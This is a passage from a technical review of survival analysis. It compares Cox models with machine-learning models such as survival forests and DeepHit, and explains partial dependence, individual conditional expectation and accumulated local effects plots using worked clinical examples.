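Flexible models improve on a linear Cox model only when the data contain effects it misses and enough patients to estimate them. Rossi, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cox Models*, simulated patients whose log-hazard depended on x₁ + x₂x₃ + cos(6x₄), which has a linear term, an interaction and a periodic term. With 300 training patients, the linear Cox model ranked patients best. Boosted trees overtook it at 600, two neural networks at 1,200, and the forest and DeepHit at 2,400. When the true effects were linear and proportional, the Cox model reached its best score with 300 patients and no other model beat it at any size. These thresholds depend on the strength of the signal. Shamsutdinova and colleagues found that 500 patients were enough in simpler simulated data with four predictors.

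Flexible models can offer larger gains over the Cox model when effects change over time. In another simulation by Rossi and colleagues, the Cox model scored 0.66 on Antolini's C-index, boosted trees with the Cox loss almost 0.80, and SurvTRACE, a neural network that does not assume proportional hazards, 0.90. Antolini's index allows the ranking of two patients to change over time. On Harrell's C-index, SurvTRACE scored no better than the boosted trees. Similarly, in METABRIC, a real dataset on 1,903 breast cancer patients, models without proportional hazards came out ahead only on Antolini's index. An analyst who uses Harrell's index can therefore miss the advantage of a flexible model.

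The simulated data were extreme, because Rossi and colleagues designed them so that the predictors almost determined the event time. In *Machine learning for survival analysis*, Boček and Štěpánek simulated effects that changed with the logarithm of time. With 2,500 or 5,000 patients, the forest and the plain Cox model scored within 0.012 of each other on Harrell's index. That index may have hidden a difference, but any ranking measure would also show little benefit from modelling a change that rarely alters which patients are at higher risk. The models also performed very similarly on real data from 11,435 intensive-care patients, of whom 5,036 died, so a large sample alone is not enough to justify a black-box model.

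In the 34-dataset benchmark, the Cox model lost its lead on datasets where a standard test rejected its assumptions, and on datasets with at least 1,000 people. In both groups, boosted models ranked best on the C-index. Burk and colleagues point out that the groups overlap, because the test detects more violations in larger samples.

Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for flexible models in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*. They dispute the view that Cox models are generally good enough, and attribute it to benchmarks that left out neural networks, large datasets or both. Their benchmark covers 10 methods and 49 datasets of 26 to 100,000 observations. A penalised Cox model was a sound default on small and medium datasets, but DeepHit, DeepSurv and the boosting program XGBoost did better on large ones. DeepHit ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer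 than 5,000 observations and at the top on those with more. Several neural networks had worse Brier scores when there were very many predictors.

Two details weaken the result for large datasets. Methods that ran out of time or memory received the worst rank, so DeepHit's rank rose partly because other methods did not finish. The Cox models also included only linear effects, so it is unknown how much of the gap a few nonlinear terms would have closed.

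Dening and colleagues also show that the tuning measure can determine the outcome of a comparison. Choosing XGBoost's settings by the integrated Brier score instead of the C-index lowered its Brier score by 0.083, a large change given that predicting 0.5 for everyone scores 0.25, and barely changed its C-index. A flexible model with poor survival probabilities may therefore only need different tuning. Neither large benchmark covers the pretrained tabular models that *SurvICL* compares, so the benchmarks' conclusions may not apply to those models.

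### Cox models with curves and interactions

A forest may predict better than a linear Cox model only because a variable's effect is curved, and an analyst can add that curve to the Cox model by hand. The standard tool is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. To fit one for age, the analyst replaces age with three or four transformed versions of it and estimates a coefficient for each. These coefficients mean little individually, but together they define a curve of the log-hazard against age. The difference in the curve's height between two ages is the log hazard ratio between them. The analyst can calculate its standard error from the standard errors and correlations of the coefficients, and use a joint test to check whether the curve departs from a straight line.

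An interaction lets the effect of one predictor depend on another. Suppose a treatment has a coefficient of −0.40 at age 60, and its interaction with age adds 0.02 to that coefficient for each additional year. The hazard ratio for treatment is then exp(−0.60) = 0.55 at age 50, exp(−0.40) = 0.67 at age 60, and exp(0) = 1 at age 80. The treatment no longer has a single hazard ratio, but a short table of ratios by age, with intervals, shows the whole effect. An interaction between a predictor and time works the same way and relaxes the proportional hazards assumption.

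The analyst still has to choose the terms. Choosing them from clinical knowledge, before looking at the outcomes, avoids overoptimistic p-values and confidence intervals but may miss an interaction that nobody suspected.

### Additive and neural additive models

A generalised additive survival model estimates a curve for every numerical predictor without requiring the analyst to choose its shape:

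ln h(t|x) = ln h₀(t) + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The Cox model is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line, fⱼ(xⱼ) = bⱼxⱼ. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from the log baseline hazard leaves the predictions unchanged, so software usually centres each curve to average zero in the data. Only differences in height within a curve are meaningful. If the curve for tumour size is at 0.05 for 20 mm and 0.35 for 30 mm, the hazard ratio for 30 mm versus 20 mm is exp(0.30) = 1.35 for patients who are otherwise alike.

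These curves and the baseline make up the whole model, whereas a plot computed from a forest only summarises it. A reader could work out a patient's relative hazard from the sum of the p curves' heights. The model assumes that tumour size has the same effect on the log-hazard at every age, unless the analyst adds a joint surface f(size, age). In the form above, it also assumes that the effects stay constant over time.

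The traditional version builds the curves from splines, using a penalty to keep them smooth, and gives approximate intervals around them. In the benchmark by Burk and colleagues, it had one of the four best average ranks on the C-index but did not rank above the plain Cox model on the Brier score.

Neural additive models replace each spline with a small neural network that takes only one predictor as input. CoxNAM, as *CoxSE* (2024) describes it, puts the sum of these networks into the Cox formula, so its curves can be read as above. The similarly named *SurvNAM* (Utkin, Satyukov and Konstantinov, 2021) instead explains an existing black box by fitting the sum of curves to its predictions, and the black box continues to make the predictions.

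PseudoNAM drops proportional hazards by predicting survival probabilities directly. It first gives every patient a pseudo-value, a number that stands in for the patient's status at time t even if censoring has hidden it. With n patients, the pseudo-value of patient i is

n × Ŝ(t) − (n − 1) × Ŝ₋ᵢ(t)

where Ŝ is the Kaplan–Meier estimate from everyone and Ŝ₋ᵢ is the estimate without patient i. For the four breast cancer patients in the background section, Ŝ at month 24 was 0.375. Without C, who moved away at month 15, it is 0.333, so C's pseudo-value is 4 × 0.375 − 3 × 0.333 = 0.5. The values for A, B and D are 0, −0.5 and 1.5, and all four average 0.375. Some lie outside the range from 0 to 1, which is harmless because they serve only as targets for an ordinary regression. The resulting curves describe survival at month 24, not the hazard.

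*Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) notes that PseudoNAM has no interactions and can be biased when censoring depends on the predictors, because a single Kaplan–Meier curve treats everyone's censoring alike. The paper instead uses survival stacking, which turns the data into a classification task. Each patient contributes one row for every event time at which they are still at risk, labelled by whether they have the event at that time. *dnamite* (2025), a Python package for neural additive models, also estimates survival curves without assuming proportional hazards.

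Neural curves are as easy to look at as spline curves, but a network does not provide the intervals that a spline model does, and a bend in its curve may be noise. When two predictors are strongly correlated, any additive model can shift part of the effect from one curve to the other with little change in its predictions. The two large benchmarks did not test CoxNAM or PseudoNAM, so they do not show whether these models predict better than splines. Dening and colleagues did test CoxKAN, a network that yields a written formula for the log-hazard. It ranked patients competitively, but its Brier score worsened as the number of predictors grew.

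### Single survival trees

Survival trees date back to the early 1980s, according to Chen. A small tree is probably the easiest survival model to explain. It shows interactions directly, since the second split can differ between branches, and the survival curves in its end nodes can cross.

A single survival tree handles gradual effects badly. If it splits at 30 mm, patients with tumours of 29 and 31 mm may receive very different predictions, while those with tumours of 31 and 80 mm receive the same one. As in a forest, the splits vary from sample to sample and exaggerate the differences between groups, so the analyst should redraw the end-node survival curves with new patients. In the preprint of their neutral comparison, Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) list single trees among the few models that ranked patients worse than the Cox model. A tree is therefore better suited to describing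 risk groups than to replacing a well-fitted regression.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than on black boxes explained afterwards. In her view, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes for tabular data with meaningful predictors. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

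She also argues that explanations of black boxes are inherently unreliable. A simple explanation that reproduced the black box exactly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some people, and a user cannot tell whether it is wrong for the person in front of them. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

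The survival benchmarks support her claim about accuracy for small and medium tables of clinical predictors. They support it less well for large datasets and for imaging, where the forest's lead over a penalised Cox model reached 0.11. When the black box is more accurate, her proposed rule does not determine which model to use, and somebody has to weigh better predictions against the ability to check them.

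Her argument about explanations applies most directly to stand-in models such as SurvNAM. A partial dependence curve shows only an average of the model's predictions and is not meant to reproduce the model. Readers may still mistake that summary for a full description of the model.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that carefully testing a system's accuracy and reliability matters more than explaining how it reaches its answers. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that medicine has often had to abandon treatments that rested on plausible theories. This is a good argument against demanding explanations in place of validation, but it is less persuasive against readable models of equal accuracy. Someone reading such a model can spot a predictor that merely stands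 in for the hospital, which a validation study from the same hospitals would not reveal.

Readable models can mislead too. In the Cox model by Arias Santa and colleagues, faster growth of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles raised the hazard of Alzheimer's disease (hazard ratio 1.42), while greater variability of their volume lowered it (0.70). Steady growth also makes the volume vary, so the two predictors overlap, and the second ratio should not be read as a protective effect. Although the formula is transparent, this ratio describes how the hazard varies with volume variability among patients with the same growth rate, which few clinicians would ask about.

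Rudin's rule is still a sensible default for tabular clinical data. It requires anyone proposing a black-box model to justify it, and the evidence suggests that they will often be unable to. Applying the rule fairly means comparing the black box with a good interpretable model, and a Cox model with only linear terms may not be good enough.

### A procedure for deciding

1. **Choose the measure first.** If clinicians will use five-year survival probabilities, compare models on the Brier score at five years. Add Antolini's C-index if survival curves may cross.

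2. **Fit a well-specified Cox model.** Give numerical predictors splines, include the interactions that clinical knowledge suggests, and check proportional hazards. Add a penalty if there are many predictors for the number of events.

3. **Fit the flexible model and compare both by nested cross-validation.** An inner round of cross-validation, within the training patients only, chooses the settings, and the outer test patients play no part in that choice. Any selection of predictors or terms that uses the outcomes belongs inside the training data too. Both models must face the same splits.

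4. **Judge the size of the gain.** Shamsutdinova and colleagues provide an R package, survcompare, which runs this comparison and tests the difference. Its p-values deserve caution, because the repetitions reuse the same patients and the test treats them as independent. A difference that is clear statistically may also be too small to change any decision.

5. **Look for the source of the gain.** The package can blend the two predictions as (1 − λ) × Cox + λ × machine learning and choose the λ that ranks patients best. With the forest, the average λ was 0.14 for the diabetes data, which means that the blend was almost pure Cox, and above 0.70 for SUPPORT. This shows that the forest found something, but not what.

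Comparing a series of models can narrow down why a black-box model predicts better. Boosted trees with a single split each form an additive model, because every tree uses only one predictor. Trees with more splits can add interactions, and a model without the Cox loss, such as a forest, can add effects that change over time. Suppose the C-index is 0.70 for a linear Cox model, 0.72 for both a Cox model with splines and single-split boosting, and 0.75 for both deeper boosted trees and a forest. Nonlinear effects account for about 0.02 of the improvement and interactions for about 0.03, while time-varying effects appear to add nothing to the ranking. Differences this small need checking across data splits, since algorithms also differ in how well they suit the data.

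6. **Put what you found into the readable model and test it again.** If one interaction between age and treatment explains most of the gap, add it to the Cox model and repeat the comparison, preferably with patients who played no part in finding it. Keep the black box if a worthwhile gain remains, and test it on patients from elsewhere before anyone relies on it. Arias Santa and colleagues refitted their models on 78 patients from a second Alzheimer's study, and DeepSurv, which had matched the Cox model on the first, fell to a C-index of 0.55, while the classical models and the forest stayed between 0.74 and 0.76. With only 28 events, that result is tentative, but it shows how little an advantage or a tie in one dataset may say about the next.

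## Drawing individual and partial dependence curves

An analyst can start to explain a black-box model by changing one predictor in the patients' records and recording how the predictions change. The predictions for one patient form an individual curve, and their average over all patients forms a partial dependence curve. Friedman (2001) introduced the partial dependence curve in *Greedy Function Approximation*, mainly to interpret boosted trees, and pointed out that it works for any black-box model. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting the individual curves as well, because an average can hide large differences between cases. They called their plots individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots.

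### The procedure

1. Choose a predictor, such as tumour size, and a grid of values for it, such as 10, 30 and 50 mm.
2. Choose the time points, such as two and five years.
3. Set the predictor to the first grid value in every patient's record and leave all other predictors as they are.
4. Let the model predict a survival curve for each altered record, and read off the survival probabilities at the chosen times.
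5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other grid values.
6. Join up each patient's predictions to draw the individual curves.
7. Average the predictions over all patients, separately for each grid value and time point, to draw the partial dependence curve.

To write this as a formula, let Ŝ be the model's predicted survival function, v a grid value for predictor j, and xᵢ,₋ⱼ the values of all other predictors for patient i. With n patients, the two curves are

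ICEᵢ(t, v) = Ŝ(t | xⱼ = v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

PD(t, v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ ICEᵢ(t, v)

Baniecki, Sobieski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare* that the same definitions work for a predicted cumulative hazard. Neither formula contains a follow-up time or an outcome, so censored patients need no special treatment at this stage. Censoring affects the curves only through the fitted model.

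The grid can consist of equally spaced values, quantiles of the observed values or a random sample of them. Langbein and colleagues note that quantiles and random samples roughly preserve the predictor's distribution and so avoid unrealistic values when there are outliers. Suppose all tumours measure between 10 and 50 mm except one, which measures 120 mm. An equally spaced grid from 10 to 120 mm would place more than half of its points above 50 mm, where there is only one patient.

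The number of predictions grows quickly. With 1,000 patients, 25 grid values and 50 time points, the procedure needs 1.25 million survival probabilities for one predictor. Friedman suggested using a random subsample of the data when computing them all takes too long.

Step 3 can also create records that match almost no real patients, such as one with a very large tumour at a very early stage. When predictors are strongly correlated, such records can distort both kinds of curve.

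### Three patients worked by hand

Suppose a forest predicts the following relapse-free probabilities for three more invented patients. Their tumours actually measure 15 mm (E), 30 mm (F) and 45 mm (G).

| Patient | 2 years, 10 mm | 2 years, 30 mm | 2 years, 50 mm | 5 years, 10 mm | 5 years, 30 mm | 5 years, 50 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| F | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
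| G | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Each patient's row contains her individual curves, and the last row contains the partial dependence curves. At 10 mm and five years, for example, the average is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.55)/3 = 0.75. Only F's values at 30 mm are predictions for a patient with her actual measurement. All the others show what the model would predict if patients' measurements were different.

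The model would predict an average five-year survival probability of 0.58 if every patient's record showed a 50 mm tumour, and 0.75 if every record showed a 10 mm tumour. Shrinking a patient's tumour from 50 to 10 mm would not necessarily raise her chance of survival by 17 percentage points, because the model has learned only associations.

### Centring

E's curve starts at 0.90 and G's at 0.55, so on a plot the eye goes first to the difference in height, which comes from their other predictors. To remove it, the analyst picks a reference value v* and subtracts each patient's prediction at that value:

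centred ICEᵢ(t, v) = ICEᵢ(t, v) − ICEᵢ(t, v*)

With 10 mm as the reference, every five-year curve starts at zero. At 50 mm, E's curve has fallen by 0.17, F's by 0.29 and G's by only 0.05. The centred partial dependence curve falls by 0.17, the average of these three numbers. Centring makes it easier to see that tumour size affects the forest's prediction for G much less than for E or F, a difference that is easy to miss in the original plot.

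Goldstein and colleagues found that the smallest or largest observed value works best as the reference. But in medical data, the extremes often belong to one or two unusual patients, and any odd predictions there shift every centred curve. A common value with a clinical meaning, such as 20 mm or no treatment, is usually safer. Centring also removes each curve's starting level, so a reader can no longer see that G's predicted survival was low at every tumour size.

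### Time or predictor value on the horizontal axis

A survival prediction depends on both the predictor's value and the time, but an ordinary plot has only one horizontal axis. The analyst can put time on that axis and draw a separate curve for each grid value. For the three patients, the average curve for 10 mm passes through 0.90 at two years and 0.75 at five, and the 50 mm curve passes through 0.82 and 0.58. This layout suits predictors with only a few values, such as treatment, and resembles the Kaplan–Meier plots that clinicians know.

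When the predictor's value is on the horizontal axis, the analyst draws a separate curve for each time point. The five-year curve runs from 0.75 through 0.68 to 0.58. This layout is better for numerical predictors because it shows bends and thresholds. It also leaves more room for individual curves, since each patient has only one curve per time point. With time on the axis, each patient has one curve per grid value, so 100 patients and five tumour sizes produce 500 curves.

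When a predictor has two values, a plot of the difference in predicted survival between them over time is often enough. Baniecki and colleagues use such plots for cancer data, and describe a similar difference in a model of how long 1,235 patients in Warsaw stayed in hospital after a chest X-ray. The event is discharge, so a high "survival" probability means a long stay. In the partial dependence plot, medical devices visible on the X-ray, such as tubes, raised the average predicted probability of still being in hospital on day 20 by 0.25. An individual plot for a 78-year-old man showed that fluid around the lungs would raise his predicted probability by 0.125. The devices probably stand in for severe illness, which Baniecki and colleagues call an evident bias in the data.

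If the predicted survival curves for two groups cross over time, one group has better predicted survival before the crossing and the other does after it, which is impossible under proportional hazards. Curves for two groups can also cross when plotted against a numerical predictor. This means that the grouping variable and that predictor interact, which is compatible with proportional hazards.

Aivaliotis and colleagues confuse these two cases in their study of British women. They plotted the forest's average predicted probability of staying free of breast cancer for 15 years against age, with separate curves for women before and after the menopause. The curve for premenopausal women starts higher and falls faster, so the two cross. They state that the proportional hazards assumption does not directly allow such a crossing. But the plot shows a single time point, and a Cox model with an interaction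 between age and menopausal status could produce the same pattern. Few of the older women were premenopausal, so the premenopausal curve also rests on little data at older ages.

### Summarising over time

An analyst who wants one number per grid value can average the predicted survival over time points, but the result depends on which time points are used. If eight of ten event times fall in the first two years of a ten-year study, an average over event times gives those two years 80% of the weight.

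The restricted mean survival time avoids this because it is an area under the curve, measured in years or months. For the three patients, we can approximate it up to year five by joining the points with straight lines, starting from a survival of 1 at time 0. At 10 mm, the area is 2 × (1 + 0.90)/2 + 3 × (0.90 + 0.75)/2 = 4.38 years. At 50 mm, it is 3.92 years. The model therefore predicts about five and a half fewer relapse-free months out of the first 60 for a 50 mm tumour than for a 10 mm tumour.

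Langbein and colleagues give a simpler formula that sums the predicted survival probabilities at the observed times. This sum equals the area only if the times are one unit apart. In the example, the sum at 10 mm would be 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65, which is not a number of years. When the spacing is uneven, one has to multiply each probability by the length of the interval it represents.

The restricted mean of the partial dependence curve equals the average of the patients' restricted means. The median survival time of this average curve, however, can differ from the average of the patients' medians.

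### The choice of output scale

A constant hazard ratio of 2 squares the survival probability, so the gap between two groups' survival curves changes over time, while the gap between their log cumulative hazards stays constant.

| Survival, lower-risk group | Survival, higher-risk group | Gap in survival | Gap in log cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
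| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The gap in survival grows from 0.09 to 0.25 and then shrinks, which a reader could mistake for an effect that strengthens and then fades.

The same problem affects comparisons between patients at a single time. In the worked example, increasing tumour size from 10 to 50 mm lowered five-year survival by 0.17 for E and by 0.29 for F. This difference comes from the scale, not from an interaction between tumour size and another predictor, because the predicted cumulative hazard, −ln S, roughly triples for both (from 0.105 to 0.315 for E, and from 0.223 to 0.673 for F). For G it rises by a factor of only 1.2, so G's smaller effect is a real interaction in the model.

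Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove that even a Cox model with no interaction terms and independent predictors has interactions when its output is a hazard or a survival probability. Individual curves that are not parallel on the survival scale are therefore weak evidence that a forest has found an interaction.

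To check, the analyst can plot the log cumulative hazard, ln(−ln S). On this scale, the vertical distance between two curves is the log hazard ratio if hazards are proportional, which is ln 2 = 0.69 in the table. If the distance between the curves for two grid values stays the same over time, the model's hazards are proportional. If the distance is also the same for every patient, the predictor does not interact with the others. When hazards are not proportional, the distance at a given time is the log ratio of the cumulative hazards up to that time, not of the hazards at that time. Where the predicted survival is exactly 1, as it can be early in a forest's curves, the cumulative hazard is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

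The analyst has to transform each patient's prediction before averaging. If two patients have survival probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and a change in a predictor doubles the hazard of both, their probabilities become 0.81 and 0.01, and the average falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Calculating a hazard ratio from these averages gives ln 0.41 / ln 0.50 = 1.29, although the ratio is 2 for each patient. This is another example of the hazard ratio's non-collapsibility, caused here by averaging the probabilities before transforming them.

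Friedman's paper explains that a partial dependence curve fully describes a predictor's role in the model if the predictor's contribution is either added to or multiplied by that of the others. In a Cox model, this holds for the log-hazard, the hazard and the cumulative hazard, but not for survival. Averaging cumulative hazards would therefore recover the ratio of 2 in the example. However, the patient with a survival of 0.10 accounts for more than 95% of that average, so the curve would mostly describe the sickest patients.

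Survival probabilities are still the best choice for clinicians, who can relate them to decisions. The log cumulative hazard is more useful to the analyst, who must decide whether a widening gap between curves reflects an effect that changes over time. A plot should always have a labelled scale, because a curve that rises with tumour size means worse outcomes if it shows a hazard but better outcomes if it shows a survival probability.

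### A treatment that helps first and harms later

Langbein and colleagues built their simulation, in which the standard Cox model missed the reversal of a treatment effect, from this hazard:

h(t) = 0.15 t^(−0.9) × exp((−2.5 + 5t) × treatment + 0.7x₁)

Time t is in years, treatment is 1 for about half of the 3,000 patients, chosen at random, and x₁ is a predictor whose effect does not change over time. The log hazard ratio for treatment is −2.5 + 5t. It starts at −2.5, which is a hazard ratio of 0.08, reaches zero after six months, and is 2.5 after a year. Adding up the hazard gives the true survival curves for a patient with x₁ = 0:

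| Years | Hazard ratio | Cumulative hazard, untreated | Cumulative hazard, treated | Survival, untreated | Survival, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.31 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 1.50 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 148 | 1.56 | 3.73 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The hazards cross at six months, but the survival curves cross only at about 1.3 years, when both are near 0.21. This is because survival at any time depends on all the hazard accumulated up to then. In the first six months, treated patients accumulate 1.22 less hazard than untreated patients, and the survival curves cannot cross until the treated patients' higher hazard after six months has offset this difference. At one year, treated patients who are still event-free have 12 times the hazard of untreated ones, yet the treated group's survival is still more than twice as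 high.

A reader who takes the crossing of the survival curves as the start of the harm would therefore date it about nine months too late. The cumulative hazard is a better guide because the gap between the two groups is widest exactly when the hazards cross. The gap in survival is less reliable because it is already shrinking by then, from 0.61 at three months to 0.59 at six.

The forest's partial dependence curves for treated and untreated patients crossed, before year three according to Langbein and colleagues. The Cox model's curves could not cross, because the model makes each patient's treated curve equal to her untreated curve raised to a fixed power. Treatment is therefore either better at every time or worse at every time, for every patient and so for the average.

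The two models nevertheless had similar Brier scores. A Brier score averages the errors over all patients, so it can't show that a model predicts curves of the wrong shape for one treatment group. Langbein and colleagues conclude that analysts should look at such plots before choosing a model on its score. This is good advice, but the case for it is usually weaker than in this example. The effect here is very large, and because treatment was assigned at random, simple Kaplan–Meier curves for the two groups would also show the crossing, as would a Cox model with an interaction between treatment and time. With real data, an analyst who sees a forest's curves cross slightly should first check whether they also cross when the model is refitted on other patients.

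### Signs of trouble

#### Stacked and crowded curves

Centring individual curves makes differences in their shape easier to see when they start at very different heights. With many patients, the lines merge into a solid band. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising interactions, notes that this can hide the interesting curves. Plotting a random sample of 50 to 100 patients is usually enough to show the main patterns, though it may miss a small subgroup.

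Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking each patient's actual value with a dot, so that readers can see how far the curve extends beyond it. They also colour the curves by a second predictor to find the source of an interaction. In the Boston house price data, their forest's average curve for home age was nearly flat. Centring the curves and colouring them by number of rooms showed that predicted prices rose with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few.

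#### Averages that hide opposite effects

Goldstein and colleagues also simulated 1,000 observations in which a predictor x₂ had a slope of −5 when another predictor was negative and +5 otherwise, with each case occurring about half the time. The partial dependence curve of a boosted model was almost flat, which would suggest that x₂ did not matter, but the individual curves formed two clear bundles, one rising and one falling.

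Averages can hide such differences in medical data too. According to Aivaliotis and colleagues, earlier research links excess weight to a lower risk of breast cancer before the menopause and a higher risk after it. Their forest's curves for the weight groups ran parallel across ages, with no sign of this reversal. When they restricted the calculation to postmenopausal women, the odds ratio for obesity rose from 1.36 to 1.45. The forest predicted too poorly for these numbers to be good evidence about breast cancer, but they illustrate why analysts should draw a separate average curve for each group when clinicians expect an effect to differ between groups.

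The spread of the individual curves around their average describes differences between patients and isn't a confidence band.

#### Sparse late follow-up

Late in a study, few patients remain at risk, and the predictions become unreliable. Suppose an end node of one tree contains four patients who are still at risk in year eight, and one of them relapses. The node's cumulative hazard jumps by 1/4, which multiplies its predicted survival by exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78. Averaging over many trees smooths such jumps, but the predictions remain unreliable because the same few patients appear in most of the trees.

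Langbein and colleagues warn that late time points can add noise to an explanation, especially one that averages over time, and that researchers often don't report how they chose the time points. Their plots mark the event and censoring times along the axis, which shows where data are sparse. Printing the number of patients at risk below the plot, as in a Kaplan–Meier figure, also shows this. The analyst should end the curves where this number becomes small, and choose the time points for any summary before looking at the results.

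Sparse data along the predictor's axis cause a similar problem. Friedman marked the deciles of the predictor at the bottom of each plot so readers could see where many observations support the curve. A steep rise beyond the last mark depends on the tenth of observations with the highest predictor values.

### Software

Survival forests had partial dependence plots long before a general tool existed for survival models. The R package randomForestSRC draws them, and *ggRandomForests* (2016), a tutorial for a companion plotting package, shows how to extend them to two predictors, using either a surface or separate plots for subgroups.

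According to the documentation page *plot.variable.rfsrc*, the basic plotting function of randomForestSRC produces marginal plots unless the user sets "partial" to true. Marginal plots are faster but do not adjust for the other predictors. For survival data, the first output option is the ensemble mortality described in the background section, so a rising curve means a worse prognosis. The newer function *gg_partial_rfsrc* lets the user choose survival, cumulative hazard or mortality at one or more times. By default, it evaluates numerical predictors at 25 quantiles.

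The package can also return the predictions for every patient, time point and predictor value before averaging, as its manual on RDocumentation describes. An analyst can use these predictions to draw individual curves, or transform them to the log cumulative hazard before averaging them.

Tools for ordinary prediction models cannot be applied directly to survival models. Sol (2023), in *Demystifying Black-Box Survival Models*, found that the partial dependence functions in scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, accepted only a class probability or a single predicted number, so she had to write versions that take a survival function and a time.

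In R, the package survex fills this gap for many types of model. Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) present it as a broader successor to survxai, which is no longer maintained. The user first wraps the fitted model in an "explainer" object, which stores the data and gives all models the same interface, so one plot can show a forest next to a Cox model. For common packages this takes one command, and for other models the user supplies a function that returns predicted survival. The function predict_profile() draws individual curves for a chosen patient, model_profile() draws partial dependence curves, and model_profile_2d() handles two predictors at once.

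By default, survex outputs the survival function over time. Users can switch to the cumulative hazard, or to a single relative risk score, which removes time from the plot. When the paper appeared, survex supported only right-censored data with one type of event, so it could not explain a model that treats cancer deaths and deaths from other causes as separate events. Spytek and colleagues advise caution with individual and partial dependence curves when predictors are strongly correlated.

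## Correlated and interacting predictors

When predictors are correlated, many of the altered records used to compute a partial dependence curve describe patients who do not exist, so the curve depends on the model's predictions where it had no training data. Accumulated local effects address this problem. Average curves also hide interactions. Summary measures can describe these interactions, and other methods split a prediction into the predictors' separate and joint effects.

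### Predictions for patients who do not exist

Suppose a forest predicts relapse for 1,000 women with breast cancer, 400 of whom are premenopausal. Nearly all of these 400 are under 55. To calculate the partial dependence at age 75, the analyst sets every woman's age to 75 and leaves her menopausal status unchanged, so 400 of the altered records describe a premenopausal woman of 75.

The forest still returns a survival curve for each of them. A tree that splits on age near the top puts these records with the older women, almost all of them postmenopausal. A tree that splits on menopausal status first puts them with the oldest premenopausal women, who are about 50. The forest's prediction mixes the survival of these two groups, in proportions that depend on which splits happened to come first.

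Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, simulated an outcome that depended on x₁ but not on x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. Where there were data, their forests' predictions depended little on x₂. In the empty corners, where one predictor is high and the other low, the predictions changed with both, so the individual curves falsely suggested an effect of x₂. Neural networks' predictions in these corners varied widely from one fit to the next, so the curves from a single network could bend in almost any direction.

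If the true relationship is linear, a linear regression gives the right partial dependence lines however strongly the predictors are correlated, because it extends the same slope into regions without data. The same is true of a correctly specified Cox model on the log-hazard scale. Correlated predictors make these plots unreliable only when the model is also flexible, but Hooker and Mentch point out that this combination is very common.

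One suggestion is to draw each individual curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible given the person's other predictors. The age curve of a premenopausal woman would then be solid up to about 55. This shows readers where the model is extrapolating, but the analyst has to estimate the plausible range, which is hard with many predictors. Averaging only the solid parts is not a solution, because the average would cover different patients at different ages.

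### Averaging over similar patients

One could instead average, at each value, only over the patients who actually have roughly that value. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls this a marginal plot. If n(v) patients have a value of predictor j close to v, the curve is

M(t, v) = (1/n(v)) × Σ Ŝ(t | xⱼ = v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ), summed over those patients only.

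This removes the premenopausal women aged 75, but it mixes the effects of correlated predictors. Suppose the forest uses menopausal status but not age. The average at age 40 covers premenopausal women and the average at 70 covers postmenopausal women, so the curve changes sharply around 50 although age has no effect on any prediction. Apley compares this to omitted variable bias in regression, where the coefficient of age includes the effect of an omitted predictor.

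The marginal curve still correctly describes how predicted survival differs in the population between women of 40 and women of 70, with their other characteristics as they actually are. Freiesleben and colleagues used this kind of average for school grades. The curve is misleading only when someone reads it as the effect of age with everything else held fixed.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative also compares only similar patients, but it averages differences between predictions instead of the predictions themselves. For a numerical predictor, the calculation has six steps:

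1. Divide the predictor's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of patients in each.
2. For each patient, predict survival with the predictor set to the lower end of her own interval, and again with it set to the upper end. Leave her other predictors as they are.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second.
4. Average these differences within each interval.
5. Starting from the lowest interval, keep a running sum of the averages.
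6. Shift the whole curve up or down so that it averages zero over the patients.

Here are six more invented patients, with a model's predicted probability that each will be relapse-free at five years. The intervals for tumour size are 10 to 20, 20 to 30 and 30 to 50 mm.

| Patient | Tumour (mm) | Positive lymph nodes | Prediction at lower end | Prediction at upper end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
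| 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 19 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 23 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
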